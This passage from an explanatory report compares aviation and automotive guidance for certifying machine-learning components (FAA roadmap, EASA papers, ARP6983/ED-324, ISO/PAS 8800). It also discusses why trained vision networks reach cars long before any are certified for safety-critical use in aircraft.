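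The FAA has moved more cautiously. Its 2024 roadmap for artificial intelligence separates systems that have finished learning before use from those that keep learning in service, and favours introducing the technology in small steps, starting where the risk is low. AVSI had also concluded that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that stop learning before they enter service. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report on work that ended in September 2024, still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

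The documents differ in which learned components they cover:

| Guidance | Status in autumn 2026 | Learned components covered |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's detailed specifications | Proposal | Levels 1 and 2, with supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace |
| EASA's concept paper, third issue | Draft | Levels 1 to 3, with reinforcement learning added |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Machine learning, with a separate report planned on the gaps for reinforcement learning |
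| FAA roadmap | Published plan, not a means of approval | Fixed and continually learning systems, treated separately |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Artificial intelligence in production road vehicles |

A classifier like the one at Aston, with fixed weights and supervised training on hand-labelled images, would fall within the scope of all these documents. Supplying the required evidence would be much harder, because its developers would have to show that 96 photographs taken around Bristol represented its operating conditions.

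No authority appears, from public records, to have certified an airborne neural network that interprets camera images for a safety-critical function. EASA's September 2026 paper says developers are exploring artificial intelligence in aircraft, with crew assistance as an early use, and gives no example of an approved vision system. Vision networks may still have flown, because an experimental or advisory system can fly without such approval, as NASA's F-15 network did.

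Carmakers were selling cars with trained vision networks well before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves the software before sale. European authorities do approve new types of car, but for functions such as emergency braking they rely largely on track tests of the whole vehicle. A network can therefore reach the road without anyone outside the company tracing its weights to a requirement. Recalls and accident investigations then reveal some of the failures that an aircraft assessor would have tried to find beforehand.
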